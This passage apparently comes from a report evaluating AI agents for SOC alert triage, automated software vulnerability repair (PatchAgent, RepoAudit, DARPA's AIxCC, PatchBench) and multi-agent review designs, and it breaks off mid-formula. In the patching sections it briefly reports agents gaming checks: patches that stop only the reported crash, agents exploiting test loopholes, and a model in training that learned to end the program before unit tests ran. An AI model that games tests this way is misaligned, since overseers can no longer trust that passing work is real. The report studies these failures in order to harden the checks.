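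Additional searching often made this worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some attacks may leave fewer traces and be harder to recognize, which would produce the same pattern. But on the 120 attack alerts where both systems found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct seems to have done worse mainly because it ended up with no records more often.

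Reviews introduced more errors than they corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and introducing 79 new errors. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and introducing 132 new errors. In 74 of Self-Refine's changes, the review retrieved no new records, so the model only reinterpreted the information it already had.

Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification canceled 79 escalations and added 78, so analysts had almost the same number of alerts to read, but the number of attacks among them fell from 121 to 67. At least 63 of the 79 canceled escalations must have been real attacks, because only about 16 of the original escalations were false alarms.

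Tsegai and colleagues describe both as same-context review, so in their version of Chain-of-Verification the model could probably still see the draft while checking it. This was not true of the variants that did best on biographies, so the result may not apply to them.

The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. The average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. In four of the five approaches, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation (for ReAct, an average of 0.92 versus 1.24). This overlaps with the first problem, since finding nothing made a dismissal more likely. None of the five approaches required more evidence for a dismissal.

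### Applying the condition to triage

The paper reports the repairs and breaks but not the number of correct decisions before review, which can be calculated from its other figures. Before review, Self-Refine had 8 false alarms and an F1 of 0.665, so it must have caught 116 of the 225 attacks and missed 109. The misses and false alarms add up to 117 wrong decisions, and the other 1,130 were correct. Chain-of-Verification caught 121 attacks before review with an F1 of 0.669. These figures imply 16 false alarms, so 120 decisions were wrong and 1,127 were correct.

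| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 of 117 (13.7%) | 25 of 120 (20.8%) |
| Correct decisions broken | 79 of 1,130 (7.0%) | 132 of 1,127 (11.7%) |
| Repair rate divided by break rate | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Accuracy before and after | 90.6%, 85.6% | 90.4%, 81.8% |

Both reviews corrected errors at a higher rate than they broke correct decisions, so they were better than random changes. They still lowered accuracy because far more decisions had been correct than wrong. After its review, Chain-of-Verification made 1,020 correct decisions, two fewer than a program that dismisses everything would have made.

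Accuracy treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, so a review that lowers accuracy could still save money by catching more attacks, but neither of these two did. With Self-Refine's review, the system missed a net six more attacks and sent 51 more alerts to analysts. At the earlier prices of $10,000 per missed attack and $40 per analyst review, that costs about $62,000. With Chain-of-Verification's review, it missed 54 more attacks and sent analysts one fewer alert.

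A review that can only add escalations might do better. Self-Refine's review turned 73 dismissals into escalations, and judging by the counts, between 8 and 16 of these were attacks. If the review had been unable to cancel escalations, it would have caught more attacks but raised 57 to 65 additional false alarms. That trade is well worth making, given the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms.

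But attacks made up 18% of this sample. In the invented SOC, where they make up 0.1%, adding the same review to the same first pass would catch fewer than one extra attack a day and add about 560 to 640 false alarms. The analysts' extra work would cost at least three times as much as catching those attacks is worth.

The study tested only one fairly old model on one staged campaign, and nearly all of the attack alerts came from scanning websites for weak points. Many of the alerts resemble each other, so the 79 decisions that Self-Refine broke may reflect only a few distinct mistakes.

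The approaches also had different search limits and used different amounts of computing, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of review. The counts before and after review avoid most of this problem because both decisions come from the same investigation. A better review prompt might help, although Huang and colleagues tried three wordings with GPT-4-Turbo and all three lowered its accuracy. Newer models may change fewer correct decisions to wrong ones, but when the first pass is right 90% of the time, they would have to change far fewer for review to help.

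### Choosing a form of review

The most promising change is to have the system look for new evidence when it reviews a decision. For the accountant's login, rereading the empty device lookup can't change the probability of an attack, but looking up the address in the list of approved programs settles the decision either way. So the review should produce a query for a tool to run, and code can block any change to the decision unless the review cites a record the system didn't have before.

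This rule would have blocked the 74 changes Self-Refine made without a new record. At most 16 of those were repairs, so the rule would have prevented at least 58 errors. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 21 changes were correct.

Plain code can often determine when more searching is necessary. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) had a model collect the names and details of datasets from up to 50 research papers. A fixed workflow produced 158 records. An agent that retried when a simple rule flagged its output as empty or incomplete produced 165, and adding reflection written by the model raised the total only to 168. Each version ran once and nobody checked whether the extra records were correct, so the experiment gives little reason to add the written reflection.

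In one case, the written reflection suggested that a paper's experiments section might name more datasets, but the agent had no tool for retrieving a particular section. In triage, useful triggers for a review would include a failed search, an investigation with no records, and a dismissal that cites no evidence of a harmless cause.

The review can also run in a fresh context, where the model receives the alert, the records and the draft decision but not the reasoning behind it. This should make the model less likely to repeat the original mistake, but the evidence is weak. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested a model on finding errors planted in documents and code, and reported better results in a new session than in the session that had produced the work.

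A later reanalysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found a much smaller advantage for reviewing in a new session. F1 was 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer could see the original request. Reviewing twice in the same session didn't help in the first study, and in a related experiment a second round of review raised false positives by 62%. The multi-agent system that Tsegai and colleagues built also hides the first agent's reasoning from its reviewer, but it changes several other things too.

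A fresh reviewer still has only the records the first agent retrieved. If those records are incomplete, the reviewer may well reach the same wrong conclusion, and its agreement would give false reassurance. When the reviewer and the first agent disagree and no search can settle the question, code should escalate the alert rather than let the reviewer cancel an escalation.

Skipping review is a sensible default when the first pass is already accurate. A team can test a review on labeled alerts by recording every decision before and after it, then counting the wrong decisions it corrected and the right ones it made wrong, separately for attacks and harmless alerts. The team should also count each main type of alert separately, because Reitich found that rates averaged over a mix of tasks can be poor predictors when the mix changes.

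The repair rate will be harder to measure than the break rate, because an accurate system makes few errors to repair. Even with 117 errors, the 95% interval for Self-Refine's repair rate runs from about 9% to 21%. The top of that range is three times its break rate, well below the 9.7 times it needed.

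## Checking with a program: finding and repairing software flaws

A review of code can draw on stronger evidence than a review of alert triage, because a team can reproduce a suspected flaw and test a patch. Both are external checks, meaning their results do not depend on a model's opinion. Unlike the triage reviews, a decent set of tests rarely overturns a correct decision, because a correct patch normally passes. The bigger danger is that the tests will also pass an incorrect patch.

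### From a crash to a patch

Fuzzing finds many of the flaws in C and C++ programs. A program called a fuzzer runs the software on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. The software usually runs with a sanitizer, a tool that stops it at an invalid memory access and reports the location. An agent can then work through the following loop, shown here with a real flaw in wasm3, a program that runs WebAssembly code.

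1. Locate suspicious code. A fuzzer, a conventional code analyzer or a model reading the source points to a place. In wasm3, a fuzzer found an input that made the program read memory 88 bytes past the end of a table of instructions.
2. State the flaw precisely enough to test it. Here, the function that looks up an instruction never checks that its number is in the table.
3. Confirm the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. Software replays the input and checks that the sanitizer reports the error.
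4. Write a patch, such as a check on the number before the lookup.
5. Apply the patch, compile the program, replay the input and run the project's own tests.
6. Return any compiler error, crash report or failed test to the agent, which revises the patch and tries again.

The place where a program crashes can be far from the mistake that caused it. In wasm3, the crash occurred in a function that used the table entry, and the faulty lookup function didn't appear in the sanitizer's list of active function calls. In *PatchAgent*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave this flaw to a basic agent. The agent never read the lookup function. It put its check in the wrong place, and the patch failed validation. When they restarted the agent, it kept writing similar patches.

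### Filtering suspected flaws without running the code

*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the single agents mentioned earlier, works from the source code alone, so it can check code that doesn't compile yet or needs a lot of preparation before it will run. It is designed to look for three kinds of memory error, including the use of a null pointer (a pointer that doesn't point to anything).

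A parser first finds each place where the code creates a null pointer. The model then traces where the value can go along each path through a single function. If the value leaves the function, the agent follows it into the next one, through at most four functions. If the value reaches a statement that would use it as a real address, the agent drafts a bug report.

RepoAudit's validator then applies two checks. First, a parser compares the model's claims with the order in which statements run and discards any claim that a statement uses a value the program sets only later. Second, the model receives the whole path across functions and looks for contradictions. If a path requires a setting to be on in one function and off in the next, no input can follow it, so the agent drops the report. Only the first check is external, because the second still relies on a model's judgment, though on a much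 narrower question than whether the code is safe.

Guo and colleagues ran the agent on 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines of code.

| Version | Real bugs reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the validator | 40 | 11 | 78% |
| Without the validator | 40 | 38 | 51% |

The validator removed 27 false alarms without losing any real bugs, so it easily meets the condition for a review to help. The researchers did not test its two checks separately, so it is unclear how much the parser contributed. An audit took about 26 minutes and cost $2.54 per project with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models were more precise. Infer, a conventional analyzer from Meta, found seven real bugs with two false alarms, but it could not analyze seven of the projects because they failed to build or made Infer crash.

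In a further scan of nine projects, RepoAudit found 185 new bugs, and developers confirmed or fixed 174. More than 80% of the bugs came from two projects, libuv and memcached, so the same repeated mistake may account for many of them.

### Rejecting bad patches

PatchAgent starts later in the loop, with an input that already triggers the flaw. Its verifier applies each patch, compiles the program, replays the input and runs the project's functional tests. Some flaws arise when a program uses memory after releasing it, and Yu and colleagues noticed that a model can stop the crash by deleting the instruction that releases the memory. They therefore made the verifier also reject patches that introduce a memory leak, where the program never releases memory it no longer needs.

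PatchAgent was tested on 178 flaws from 30 programs, with up to 15 runs per flaw. The best of five models, Claude 3 Opus, repaired 85% of the flaws, and the five together repaired 92%. All five models date from 2024. With GPT-4 Turbo, PatchAgent repaired eight of ten flaws disclosed after that model's training data ended, so memorized patches can't explain all of its success.

The verifier rejected 33,336 of the models' patches across the experiment. About 45% had syntax errors, 49% failed the security test, and just under 6% stopped the crash but failed a functional test. A workflow that only replayed the crash would have accepted that last group, about 1,900 patches.

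Feedback from failed patches also helped. On a sample of 75 flaws, GPT-4o repaired 77% when it could see examples of its earlier failures and 71% when it couldn't, a difference of five flaws. But the checking took about three quarters or more of the running time.

In these results, "repaired" means only that a patch passed the tests. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is limited and that a project's existing tests may not be enough.

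### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of complete systems so far was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in August 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the final from the teams' code and the organizers' records in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*. Systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems had no general internet access, so they could not look up fixes, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account.

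The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others covered only a recent change to one. Each kind of submission earned points based on how much work it would save a developer.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
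| A verdict on whether a code analyzer's warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and a penalty reduced the scores of inaccurate teams. The organizers tested each patch against triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. Teams submitted patches after 45 minutes on average. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, and that none of the six real flaws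 in C were patched. The teams wrote three of the 11 patches without an input that triggered the flaw.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, which the presentation defines as the cost per successful submission of any kind, including verdicts and bundles, not just patches. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real). One system working alone would probably cost less per flaw, because the seven teams were mostly searching for the same flaws.

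Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Cen Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to systems breaking down, so the scores are a poor guide to which methods work best. Trail of Bits and Theori fell behind partway through, probably because one task, the network analyzer Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space.

### How the teams used models and conventional tools

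All seven teams combined models with fuzzing. Six had models produce starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually by writing short Python programs to generate them. This helps when a program only accepts data in a complicated format, which random changes rarely produce. Five teams also had agents try to write inputs that would trigger a flaw. When an agent came close but failed, its attempts went to a fuzzer, which could vary them until one worked.

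The three leading teams gave their models different amounts of freedom. Trail of Bits fixed most of the workflow in code and used mid-priced models only where conventional tools were not enough. Theori let agents direct much more of the work. Team Atlanta ran many independent methods in parallel, including eight different patching agents, and stopped as soon as one agent produced a patch that passed its checks.

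Before accepting a patch, every team rebuilt the program and replayed an input that triggered the flaw, if it had one. Six also ran the project's tests, but only two briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for related crashes.

Teams that required a crash scored lower when judging warnings from code analyzers. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits called a warning real only if they had triggered a flaw in the same place, and otherwise gave no verdict. They earned 6.0 and 1.0 points on this task. The two highest-scoring teams, with 9.7 and 8.5 points, relied mainly on a model's judgment. This is weak evidence, because there were only 13 warnings and several systems were unstable. But it is plausible that the crash requirement lowered scores, since a crash can confirm a warning but failing to produce one doesn't show that the warning is false.

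### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language, shows how an agent can satisfy a test without fixing the problem. mruby's compiler should pack a function call's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more. In one case it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read invalid memory.

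The developers corrected the count. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but the same mistake could still crash the program through other functions. Worse, if the first argument was a list, the check passed and the program silently used that list's contents as the full set of arguments.

The example comes from *PatchBench*, in which Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They collected 213 tasks in which the correct fix lies outside the functions active at the crash. For each task, they fuzzed the program to find more inputs that trigger the same flaw, along with harmless inputs. A patch had to stop all the crashes, match the output of a carefully checked reference patch on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each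 agent passed.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3 | 58.2 | 42.7 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 |

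For the three strongest agents, about four in ten of the patches that stopped the original crash failed the fuller standard. A larger budget hardly helped, and 67 tasks remained unsolved by any agent.

The specialized systems from AIxCC also did poorly in the comparison. Buttercup and RoboDuck solved fewer tasks than OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, although all three used GPT-5.6 Sol. Atlantis used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with up to four times the budget, and still did worse than simpler agents that used only one of those models with its maker's own tools. A workflow designed around the weaknesses of 2025 models may hold back newer models.

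Four in ten is probably higher than the error rate on ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose cases where the crash location is misleading. Their output comparison may also reject some acceptable patches, since two reasonable fixes can treat an unusual input differently. But agents tend to patch the crash site on other flaws too. On an older benchmark of 300 flaws, Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks. In the 92 cases where the developers' fix lay outside the active functions, 64% of Codex's patches still changed an active function.

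Old benchmarks may also overstate agents' ability because models may have memorized the published fixes. On the same 300 flaws, about 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' fixes, compared with 11% of patches from models working without an agent's tools. Shen and colleagues treat the close matches as memorized, but some may be obvious fixes that anyone would write, especially since the tools also give agents a better view of the surrounding code.

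Human inspection gives similar results. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), an agent had 20 attempts to fix each bug in a set of real bugs from Google's internal tracker. Not all of them were security flaws.

| Who reported the bug | Bugs with a patch that passed the tests | Bugs with a patch that inspectors found valid |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | 73% | 43% |
| A person | 25.6% | 17.9% |

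For roughly 30% to 40% of the bugs with a passing patch, none of the agent's patches was valid. Shen and colleagues also cite a study in which 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Human developers apparently make such mistakes less often. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 5% of human-written security patches for the Linux kernel may not fully fix the flaw, although that figure doesn't count patches that break something else.

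*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch that silences the test input but breaks part of a feature is strictly worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. "Strictly" is too strong, since even a shallow patch may block the one known attack. But the concern is serious, because a passing patch usually closes the bug report, and then nobody looks for the remaining flaw.

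Agents can also pass tests by exploiting the test setup. The same paper lists loopholes such as internet access, badly configured permissions and a repository's saved history, which may contain the real fix. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people patching flaws with a model's help, describes a model in training that had to make all the unit tests pass and learned to end the program before they could run.

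### What a crash test can't settle

A reproduced crash proves that the program has a bug, but not that an attacker could use it. Fuzzers usually run the software through a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to one part of it, and a harness may call a function in a way the finished program never does. A bug's consequences also vary. A null pointer error often just stops the program, which is serious for a hospital's server but trivial for a tool that one person runs on their own files. Nearly all the bugs in RepoAudit's nine-project scan were null pointer errors or memory leaks, and only three involved the use of released memory, which is usually the most dangerous of the three types.

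Flaws in design or access rules may not cause a crash. Suppose an online shop lets any customer open another customer's invoice. Every function runs as written, and a fuzzer reports no error. A program can test for this flaw only after someone has specified who may see which invoice. AIxCC had a related limit. Its organizers left five of the 53 projects unscored because those projects had no fuzzing harness.

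*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined applications in which text from a language model can cause harm, for example when a chatbot's unfiltered output reaches a web page. Even when tests exist for these flaws, agents struggle to pass all of them. On average, 72.3% of their patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. Agents often blocked particular words in one message path and left other paths open.

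### The burden on maintainers

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and each report takes up their time whether or not it is right. Without its validator, RepoAudit would have sent them almost one false alarm for every real bug. Duplicates are a burden too. Lacrosse, an AIxCC system, produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same planted flaw.

Wrong patches take longer to dismiss than wrong reports, because someone has to understand the code to see the problem. Most AIxCC teams had patch accuracy above 75%, but Theori's was 31.7% and Fuzzing Brain's was 23.3%. Cen Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy mainly to bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks, though both teams also submitted some patches for flaws they had not managed to trigger.

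The competition penalized errors lightly. A team that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points on a task, and Fuzzing Brain still finished fourth. A maintainer who received more than three wrong patches for each right one would probably stop reading them. A team should therefore reproduce the flaw and group the inputs that share a cause before contacting a project, then send one report with one tested patch.

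### Making the check harder to pass

The improvement that takes the least effort is to fuzz near the original crash. In PatchBench, ten minutes of fuzzing that started from the known input and stayed close to its path through the program found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from another ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing. A patch that only guards the crash site will often fail on one of these inputs.

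Checking that the patched program still behaves correctly is harder, because a team repairing a new flaw has no reference patch to compare with. The team can instead run the old and patched versions on the same harmless inputs and list every difference in output. Some differences will be intended, as in mruby, where the right fix changes results that were wrong. A person has to decide which differences are acceptable, but reading a short list of them is much easier than judging the patch from the code alone.

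The tests should run in a fresh copy of the project that the agent can't modify, without the repository's history or an internet connection. Otherwise the agent may pass by getting around the tests instead of fixing the flaw. For flaws that don't cause a crash, the team should write a test for the rule the code fails to enforce, and confirm that the unpatched version fails it before asking for a patch. A maintainer should still read any patch that passes, and check first whether it fixes the cause or only stops the crash.

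## Dividing a security decision among several agents

No equivalent of a crash test exists for a triage decision, so many designers have other agents check it. Extra agents can also search several logs at once. But they cost more, and each receives only the part of the case that the software or the other agents pass on.

### Four kinds of team

The agents in a team often run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools and history. Teams differ mainly in who communicates with whom.

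- Independent: several agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their answers. Three agents might each investigate the same alert and then vote.
- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns parts of the work, checks the results and combines them. It might send one agent to the login records and another to the network traffic.
- Decentralized: the agents exchange findings directly and try to agree, usually over several rounds of debate.
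- Hybrid: an orchestrator runs the team, but some agents can also contact each other directly.

### Teams and single agents on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared all four team types with a single agent. It tested 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by using more computation. The table shows how the average scores of two team types compared with the single agent's.

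| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all four team types and six benchmarks was −0.3%.

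Kim and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to whether a task splits into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent took three turns to look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the item. A centralized team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. The messages between them used budget that the single agent spent on the task.

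Triage includes both parallel and sequential work. For the accountant's login at 2:40 a.m., plain code can look up the device, the address and the mailbox history at the same time, without extra agents. Deciding what to search next after a surprising result is sequential, and splitting that decision among agents would probably make it worse.

The researchers also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This held in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. The threshold is only a rough guide, because decentralized teams did 5.6% better on the office tasks, where the single agent solved 62.9%. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

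The study reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold in centralized ones, where an orchestrator checks the work. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Task failure rates differed much less, at 53.4% for single agents, 63.0% for independent teams and 53.7% for centralized teams. The independent teams also used a weak method to combine their answers, joining them together without comparing them or counting votes.

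Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would perform. It explained only about 37% of the variation in held-out scores (R² = 0.373). A version that used only the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents did almost as well (R² = 0.360), so the detailed measures of teamwork added little. The full model picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks used to build it. None of the six is a security benchmark, although the command-line tasks include some security work. The study is good evidence that teams of agents can hurt as well as help, but it doesn't show how they perform in a SOC.

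### AIDA: investigate, challenge, decide

Tsegai and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a triage team. Their study of five common approaches led them to build AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). Three of its four roles are language-model agents, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches, one at a time.
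2. The Executor validates and runs each search, retries temporary failures, and records whether the search found records, found nothing or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposed decision. It has to cite the records that support the decision and state its confidence.
4. The Adversary receives the proposal and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that a record contradicts the proposal or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
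5. The Judge compares the proposal and the objection with the records. It then escalates the alert, dismisses it, or sends it back with a request for particular evidence. In the third round it has to decide.

The system writes every step to an append-only ledger, where it can add entries but never change or delete them. An analyst can later see which records the agents had when they made each decision.

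AIDA also requires different evidence for escalating an alert and for dismissing it. To escalate, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs either evidence of a harmless cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert, and a search that finds nothing isn't enough by itself.

In the mail-server case described earlier, the Adversary objected that the Strategist's proposal to escalate rested only on the frequency of the logins. It also pointed out that the rule's label for the alert, "Valid Accounts", applies to every successful login. The Judge found no concrete evidence of an attack and considered the login history complete enough to dismiss the alert.

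That was the correct decision, but the same reasoning could clear an intruder who used a stolen password from a machine inside the company. The main sample contains no attack of that kind.

AIDA, the multi-agent system used earlier to illustrate the metrics, missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its F1 was 0.958, and it caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five common approaches had missed. With GPT-4.1, each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

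### What the extra agents contributed

The approaches compared with AIDA in these results differ from it in many ways besides the number of agents. To separate the effects, Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks, removing roles one at a time. The counts below are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Version | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
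|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full team scored 0.035 higher than the Strategist alone, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.004 to 0.093, so there may be no real difference. Each missed four attacks. The full team did significantly better than the version in which the Adversary made the final decision, which suggests that an agent whose job is to object shouldn't also decide.

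In the records from the full test, the Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, correctly canceling a false alarm each time. The Strategist's own proposals must therefore have missed the same seven attacks as the finished system and raised 43 false alarms instead of the system's 12, which gives the proposals an F1 of about 0.90. The Adversary and the Judge did not catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed.

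Their review still worked much better than the same-context reviews described earlier, repairing 31 of 50 wrong decisions and breaking none of the 1,197 correct ones. But the repairs may not be very varied. The mail-server alert was one of them, and in a second scenario the Judge canceled seven more false alarms about mail logins. A narrow rule in code might remove many of these without extra agents.

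The large drop in missed attacks therefore came from the Strategist. It used the same model, search tools and five-search limit as ReAct, which missed more than half of the attacks. But the Strategist had better instructions, which were to treat a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation, to try other searches after an empty result, and not to assume an alert is harmless because records are missing. The Executor also gave it a cleaner account of each search. Only 10 of AIDA's 225 attack investigations had a search that returned nothing, compared with at least 97 for each of the five approaches.

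One instruction suited this test particularly well because it told the Strategist that the alert's text may be the only sign of a scanning attack, and nearly all the attack alerts came from scans. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same campaign. A SOC should therefore expect to write and test its own instructions.

Most of AIDA's improvement may come from clear rules about evidence and a careful search process, which a single agent can also have. The choice of model also mattered more than the number of agents. On the 300 alerts, AIDA scored 0.952 with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B but only 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama, sending cases back for another round corrected 18 decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong.

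### CORTEX: a specialist for each type of alert

AIDA divides one investigation into proposing, objecting and deciding. CORTEX divides the work by type of alert. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, describe a centralized team from George Mason University and the company Fluency Security:

1. An orchestrator manages the process.
2. A second agent matches the alert to one or more playbooks, for example for a new user account or an unusual login.
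3. A specialist agent for each playbook searches the logs and user records.
4. A final agent combines the findings. If any playbook calls for escalation, it escalates the alert.

The researchers compared CORTEX with a single ReAct-style agent that had the same tools, using investigations from real SOCs.

| | Single agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on alerts that needed action | 0.66 | 0.78 |
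| Reported false-positive rate | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Tokens per alert | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Tool calls per alert | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Median time | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

CORTEX scored better but used more than five times as many tokens, about the same ratio as between AIDA and its Strategist. Wei and colleagues did not remove parts of the system to see which ones helped, and they give no figure for missed attacks. Their false-positive rate is hard to interpret because they say they calculated it on alerts the system judged not to need action. Errors among those alerts would be missed incidents rather than false alarms.

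Many of the playbooks also contain fixed decision rules. For instance, a risky Office 365 login needs action only if its risk score is above 1,000 and the account has other recent high-risk activity. Ordinary code could apply that rule after one database query. The improvement may therefore come from the rules, the extra searches or the specialist agents, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

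Some of the rules would also miss attacks. The playbook for PowerShell, a Windows tool that both administrators and intruders use, escalates malicious commands only if the user is an administrator. An intruder often starts with an ordinary employee's account, so a specialist that follows this rule perfectly will dismiss the early stage of such an attack, whatever the other agents do.

### The arithmetic of voting

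CORTEX escalates an alert if any playbook does, while many other systems take a majority vote. Suppose three checkers each miss 40% of attacks and their errors are independent. A majority vote misses an attack if at least two of them do:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

The vote therefore misses 35% of attacks, only slightly fewer than the 40% that one checker misses. If any one of the three checkers can escalate, the system misses an attack only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%.

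When any checker can escalate an alert, their false alarms also add up. The next table applies the rules to the invented SOC, with 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts a day, and assumes that each checker escalates 1.2% of harmless alerts. A missed attack costs $10,000 and a review $40, as before.

| Rule | Attacks missed per day | Alerts to review per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 4 | 126 | $45,000 |
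| Majority of three | 3.5 | 11 | $35,600 |
| Any of three | 0.6 | 365 | $21,000 |

About half of the saving from majority voting comes from removing false alarms, and the rest comes from missing slightly fewer attacks. Letting any single checker escalate costs even less, because a missed attack costs as much as 250 reviews.

Real checkers don't make independent errors. If the misses of the five approaches on ALERT-BENCH were independent, the number of attacks missed by all five would be about

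225 × (91/225) × (116/225) × (122/225) × (115/225) × (158/225) ≈ 9.

In fact, all five missed 26 attacks. All five also caught 32, when about four would be expected if their results were independent. This agreement is unsurprising, since they used the same model and tools, and some attacks leave clearer traces than others.

The five approaches raised 153 false alarms on 143 different alerts, close to the overlap expected if their errors were independent. So little overlap is the worst case for a rule that lets any one of the five escalate an alert. That rule would have caught 199 attacks but also sent 14% of harmless alerts to analysts, or about 1,400 false alarms a day in the invented SOC. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification raised 134 of the 153 false alarms, so it would make sense to leave those two out.

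All five approaches missed the same 26 of 225 attacks, so no way of combining their answers could catch more than 199, or 88.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes this point about systems that choose among several models' answers, which can't be right when every model is wrong. AIDA exceeded the limit because it investigated the alerts differently instead of choosing among the same five answers.

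### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies should make the errors less alike, but it seems to help less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

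k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

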